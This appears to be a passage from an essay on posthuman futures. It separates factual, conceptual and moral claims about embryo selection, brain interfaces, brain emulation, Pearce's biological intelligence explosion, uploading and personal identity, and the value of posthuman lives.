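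More rounds would help separate these explanations if forecasters chose their correction in advance and applied it to unresolved questions. If the corrected forecasts beat the baseline, the earlier surprises came at least partly from bias. If many corrections, expert groups or statistical models beat the baseline at six months but none did at three years, a horizon somewhere between the two would be the better explanation. The institute surveys its panel every month, so it could collect much of this evidence by repeating the same questions at several fixed ranges and continuing long enough to score the forecasts.

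## Factual, conceptual and moral claims about posthuman futures

Many people who predict what will follow superintelligence expect altered humans as well as machines. Eden counts the arrival of these posthumans as a separate singularity from the machine one. Measurement can settle only the factual claims about posthumans, such as the claim that embryo screening will raise children's average IQ by ten points by 2050. Other claims are conceptual, such as the claim that a computer copy of someone's brain would still be that person, which depends partly on what "same person" means. Others are moral, such as the claim that a world of posthumans would be better than this one.

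### Who counts as posthuman

In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) admits that the word "posthuman" often causes more confusion than clarity. He defines a posthuman as a being with at least one capacity that greatly exceeds what any current human could attain without new technology. The capacities he considers are healthspan (the capacity to stay fully healthy, active and productive), cognition, and emotion (the capacity to enjoy life and respond fittingly to events and people). Because one such capacity is enough, a posthuman needn't be superintelligent.

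Eden, following Kurzweil, uses "posthuman" for people who have merged their biology with technology. In everyday use, the word often suggests a new species. The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles, in *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), uses it for a way of thinking about the self as information that happens to have a body. In her sense, people can become posthuman without any change to their abilities.

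Three hard cases show how far the definitions diverge.

| Case | Bostrom's definition | Merger with technology | New species |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person who is still vigorous at 170 after a drug treatment | Yes | No | No |
| A person who relies on an AI for most thinking | Depends on whether the AI's abilities count as the person's | Probably | No |
| An emulation of an ordinary brain, running at normal speed | Not for cognition, perhaps for healthspan | Unclear, since nothing biological remains | Unclear, since it has no biological offspring |

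A long life alone doesn't make someone posthuman under Bostrom's definition. Jeanne Calment lived to 122, but he points out that she was far less vigorous by then than in her twenties. He doesn't specify how long a healthspan must be to qualify. A capacity can exist long before anyone can observe it. If a treatment stopped a 30-year-old from ageing, she would be posthuman at once, but doctors might need a century to confirm it.

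The second case raises a dispute about where a mind ends. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a 2020 survey in which 51% of the philosophers who answered accepted or leaned towards the view that a mind can extend into tools outside the body, and 37% rejected it. Researchers could avoid the dispute by testing the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. If the AI does as well alone as with the person, the person adds nothing to the result, and it would be odd to credit the person with a posthuman capacity.

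Bostrom says that a posthuman emotional capacity would be "much more excellent" than any current human could achieve unaided, and he concedes that people's judgements of excellence depend on their values. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about someone's feelings but disagree about whether that person is posthuman.

### Several claims in one sentence

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil describes the singularity as the culmination of a merger between people's biological thinking and their technology. He says the resulting world will still be human but will transcend its biological roots. In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, the philosopher David Pearce suggests that "biological humanity may aspire to grow up", so that present-day humans, like small children, become extinct. Each claim combines a forecast, a view of what counts as human, and a value judgement.

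| Kind of claim | Kurzweil | Pearce |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | People will merge their thinking with machines. | No unmodified humans will be left. |
| Conceptual | The result will still be human. | The successors will be humanity at a later stage of its life. |
| Moral | Leaving biology behind is an improvement. | The change is a kind of maturing, and so is welcome. |

Pearce's comparison with growing up makes the forecast sound gentler than it is. Nobody dies when a child becomes an adult, but if unmodified people die out while modified people have children, one group has replaced another. Someone could accept Pearce's forecast and reject his comparison, or accept both and still regret the change.

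### Embryo selection

The best numbers on human enhancement concern embryo selection, in which parents using in vitro fertilisation choose among several embryos by their genes. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos, rather than one at random, would raise IQ by about 11.5 points on average. They thought modest enhancement might be feasible within five to ten years, and that selection on its own would have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years.

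A simple formula reproduces their figure and shows what it depends on:

average gain from the best of ten = 1.54 × 15 × √(R²/2)

The best of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and IQ has a standard deviation of 15. R² is the share of the population's variation in IQ that the genetic predictor explains. It is divided by 2 because siblings vary genetically only about half as much as the population does.

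| Predictor | R² | Gain from the best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| The one Shulman and Bostrom's figure implies | 50% | 11.5 points |
| An upper bound from 2016–17 data | 33% | about 9 points |
| A later upper bound | about 14% | 6 points |
| An existing predictor | 4.9% | 3.6 points |

*Embryo Selection For Intelligence* gives the upper bound of 9 points. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* gives the 6 points and the 4.9% for an existing predictor. The gain of 3.6 points follows from the formula. In 2019, Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated a gain of only about 2.5 points with the predictors of the time.

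The estimates have fallen partly because a genetic score can appear to predict better than it does. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that a score may pick out families or ethnic groups that do well for social reasons. This doesn't help in choosing between embryos, which all have the same parents. Researchers therefore need to check whether the sibling with the higher score does better. They can do this now with adults who have already taken IQ tests, without waiting for selected embryos to grow up.

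Shulman and Bostrom were roughly right about the timing, since companies now sell such screening, but the gains look to be about half their estimate or less. None of these gains would come close to producing a posthuman. A gain of 6 points raises a child's expected IQ from 100 to 106, and billions of people already score higher.

Much larger gains would require repeating the selection. In iterated embryo selection, technicians would grow eggs and sperm from the stem cells of the best embryos, combine them to make new embryos, and select again. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* describes how this could complete several generations of selection in a fraction of the time a child takes to grow up, and perhaps raise a trait by several standard deviations. The main obstacle is deriving the eggs and sperm. Researchers have raised healthy mice from eggs grown from stem cells, but this is not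 evidence that ten rounds would be safe in people.

Shulman and Bostrom put the upper limit on gains from ten rounds of embryo selection at 130 IQ points, which would raise an average score of 100 to 230. IQ scores reflect a person's rank in the population, and 230 is far above the score that even the highest rank among living people would give. A forecast of such gains therefore needs to name the tasks people could do rather than give a score.

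### Brain interfaces and emulation

Brain–computer interfaces have mostly restored lost abilities. In *A High-Performance Speech Neuroprosthesis* (2023), Francis Willett and colleagues decoded attempted speech from the brain of a woman with paralysis at 62 words a minute, compared with about 150 in ordinary conversation, and got about a quarter of the words wrong. In *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* (2024), Nicholas Card and colleagues got 97.5% of a man's words right, at about 32 words a minute.

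Robert Hampson and colleagues came closer to enhancement in 2018. They recorded activity in the memory centres of a few epilepsy patients, then stimulated the same areas with patterns associated with successful recall. The patients' memory scores rose by about 35% over their own baselines. Because epilepsy often damages memory, this doesn't show that the method would help a healthy person, let alone take anyone past the best human performance. A trial in healthy volunteers could test that, but few surgeons would put electrodes in a healthy brain to do it.

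An emulation would reproduce a particular brain in a computer. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, divide the work into recording the brain's activity, mapping its structure, and simulating it. Mapping has advanced quickly. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues built a simulation based on that wiring that correctly predicted which neurons respond to sugar and trigger feeding, even though it treated all neurons as electrically alike.

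In April 2025 the MICrONS project published the wiring of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, with about 500 million connections, together with recordings from about 75,000 of its neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a volume of more than a million cubic millimetres.

Even a small nervous system is hard to emulate. Biologists published the wiring of the 302 neurons in the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986, but nearly forty years later no simulation reproduced everything the worm does. A wiring map doesn't show how strongly one neuron affects another, or how hormones and other chemicals change that effect. A fair test of an emulation is whether it predicts brain activity that its builders didn't use to make it. Researchers can apply this test to flies and fish now, but they can't apply it to humans until someone builds an emulation of a human brain.

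### Pearce's biological explosion

Pearce thinks that biological minds could also have an intelligence explosion. It would start with parents choosing genes for their children, who would grow up more intelligent and choose better genes for their own children. This is Good's mechanism with people in place of machines. But Pearce expects the gains to take hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, and says this would not be a "BioSingularity".

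The arithmetic supports him. At 25 years a generation, the 49 rounds of 10% gains needed for a hundredfold increase would take about 1,200 years. Even if intelligence doubled every generation, the increase would take about 175 years. Both figures far exceed the decades that Chalmers allowed, so the loop would be explosive only by comparison with natural evolution. Because its rounds have a fixed length, the loop also can't have a finite-time singularity. Growth could still be super-exponential if each generation made a larger percentage gain than the one before, but nothing in the evidence on embryo selection suggests this.

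Iterated embryo selection could fit ten rounds of selection into a few years, but the more intelligent people it produced couldn't improve the method until they had grown up and trained as scientists. A full round of self-improvement would therefore still take more than twenty years, though each round might bring a much larger gain.

Pearce hopes for an explosion driven by adults who edit their own genes. These "biohackers" would use AI and computer simulations to design changes to their brains, then use their improved minds to design better ones. The generation time is the time it takes to design an edit, deliver it and find out whether it works. If that took a year and each round brought a 10% gain, people could reach 100 times the starting level in 49 years, which most people would call an explosion.

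Pearce himself gives a strong reason to doubt such short rounds. Controlled trials of genetic changes in long-lived humans would take decades, and he thinks ethics committees would reject most of them anyway. Self-experiments would be quicker but much harder to learn from. People differ genetically, and edits have side effects. He gives the example of a strain of mice that learned better after scientists gave them extra copies of one gene, but also seemed more sensitive to pain. He suggests countering this with a second edit that reduces pain, and admits that the complications soon multiply.

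Accurate simulations might replace some of the trials, but they would need to predict how changing one gene alters a whole person's thinking, which is close to what an emulation would have to do. And if AI designed the edits and ran the simulations, the AI would be the fast part of the loop. Pearce also predicts exponential growth in the number of genetic rewrites, but a thousand edits wouldn't necessarily make anyone more intelligent than ten would. No controlled trial has yet shown that a gene edit raises healthy adults' scores on tasks they haven't practised, which would be a first step towards testing his idea.

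### Would an upload be the same person?

Transferring a mind to a computer is called uploading. In the sudden version that Chalmers describes, technicians freeze a brain, scan it layer by layer, and load the result into a computer. The scanning destroys the brain. In the gradual version, tiny devices learn to imitate individual neurons and replace them one at a time while the person stays awake.

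Someone considering either procedure has reason to worry about whether the upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person. On consciousness, Chalmers imagines gradually replacing a brain's neurons with artificial parts that behave exactly like them. If consciousness were lost, either replacing a single neuron would end it, or it would slowly fade while the person went on insisting that nothing had changed. He finds both very hard to believe and concludes that consciousness would probably remain. The argument is persuasive but rests on what seems plausible, and he accepts that there is no "consciousness meter" to check it with.

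His argument that a person would not survive a sudden upload starts with a scan that leaves the brain intact. Afterwards there are two conscious beings, BioDave in the old body and DigiDave in the computer. Most people would say Dave is BioDave and DigiDave is a copy. But DigiDave would be exactly the same if the scan had destroyed the brain, so it is hard to see why destroying BioDave should turn the copy into Dave.

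The opposite argument uses gradual replacement. Suppose surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain every month. It seems absurd that he would die in any particular month, so he should still be Dave after 100 months, when nothing biological is left. If he survives that, he should survive the same process in a day, an hour or a second, and a replacement that takes a second is hardly different from a sudden upload.

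The two conclusions contradict each other, so at least one of the arguments is flawed. A defender of sudden uploading can compare the BioDave case to a worm that splits in two, and say that Dave survives as both. An opponent can reply that the stages in between matter, because a ship whose owners replace every plank over the years is still the same ship, but a replica built from scratch is not. Chalmers is fairly confident that people would survive gradual uploading, but unsure about sudden uploading.

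Philosophers as a group are less optimistic. In the 2020 survey, 27.5% of those who answered thought that someone whose brain was replaced with a digital emulation would survive, and 54.2% thought the person would die. The question didn't distinguish gradual from sudden replacement. Some of the pessimists probably doubted that an emulation would be conscious, since only 39% of respondents to another question expected any future AI systems to be conscious.

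The upload's behaviour could reveal some failures. If DigiDave remembered nothing of Dave's life, people who think identity depends on memory and character would say that the upload had failed. But if the upload is accurate, DigiDave will recognise Dave's friends, tell his stories and sincerely claim to be him whether or not Dave has survived, so this behaviour is not evidence either way. Better brain scans wouldn't help, because people who disagree about whether Dave survived already agree about what the scans would show. Even a consciousness meter would show only whether DigiDave was conscious, not whether he was Dave.

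Chalmers considers two explanations for why it remains an open question whether an upload of Dave would be Dave. There may be a further fact about survival that the physical and mental facts don't settle. Or there may be no such fact, and once people know what is continuous and what isn't, they can only decide how much each kind of continuity matters to them. In that case, the claim that the upload is Dave expresses partly a choice about words and partly a value judgement.

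He also predicts that if gradual uploading becomes common, most people will come to regard it as survival. That is a factual claim, and a survey could test it one day, but the survey wouldn't show whether people do survive gradual uploading, since everyone could believe it and be mistaken.

### Would a posthuman future be better?

Bostrom sorts the objections to creating posthumans into five levels. The first three are factual: it can't be done, it would be too costly or dangerous, or it would be bad for society. The last two are that posthuman lives would be worse than human ones, and that even if they were good, becoming posthuman wouldn't benefit the humans who did it. An opponent who accepted that the first three were wrong could still hold either of the last two.

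Bostrom defends the modest claims that some possible posthuman lives would be very good and that, for most people, some way of becoming posthuman could be good for them. Neither claim implies that posthuman lives would be good in general, or that anyone should hurry to become posthuman.

Bostrom draws some of his support from evidence that researchers can check. In one survey, only 27% of respondents wanted to live to 100 or beyond, but 64% said it would be worth eating carefully, exercising and avoiding alcohol and stress if doing so would get them there. In a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, about 41% would not give up any of their remaining time for excellent health. Bostrom infers that people value long life more than they admit, and that the old, who know most about it, usually want more. Repeating the survey with a guarantee of good health would be a better test, since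 many people assume that extra years would be years of illness.

Such results show what people want, and Bostrom grants that wanting something doesn't make it good. He also argues that the range of possible posthuman lives is much larger than the range of human ones, and compares humans to a tribe that has always lived in a narrow valley and would be wise to suspect that the vast country outside contains something valuable. This is a reasonable argument that some posthuman lives would be excellent. It is an equally good argument that some would be more terrible than anything people have known, so it can't show that opening up the whole range would be an improvement.

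Pearce goes further, writing that control over the brain's reward system can "guarantee" experiences glorious beyond human imagination, because edited people would be unable to feel anything unpleasant. Part of this can be tested. A few people are born unable to feel pain, and they often suffer serious burns and fractures because nothing warns them. People in Pearce's future would need some other warning, perhaps a drop from great pleasure to mild pleasure, and researchers could in principle test whether that protects people as well as pain does. Whether a life without suffering would be the best kind of life is a separate question. In the 2020 survey, about 13% of philosophers leaned towards the view that well-being consists entirely of good experience, while 53% favoured a list of several things that are good in themselves.

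The claim that becoming posthuman would be good for the person who does it also depends on whether that person survives the change. Bostrom thinks survival is most secure if the change is gradual and freely chosen, adds abilities without removing any, and leaves memories, relationships and basic desires largely in place. Researchers can check most of these conditions, but not whether meeting them is enough for the person to survive.

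Suppose all the checkable premises are true. The treatment is safe, cheap and available to everyone, society copes well, and the people who take it remember their old lives and say the new ones are better. Someone may still believe that what is good for a creature depends on the kind of creature it is. On this view, a clover would not benefit from becoming a rhododendron, however well rhododendrons live. Bostrom's best reply is that adults have far greater capacities than infants, and people consider it a misfortune if a child never develops them. His opponent can answer that growing up is part of a human life, while becoming posthuman means leaving it. More data about how posthumans live wouldn't settle this disagreement, which is about whether the standard for a good life should change when the creature does.
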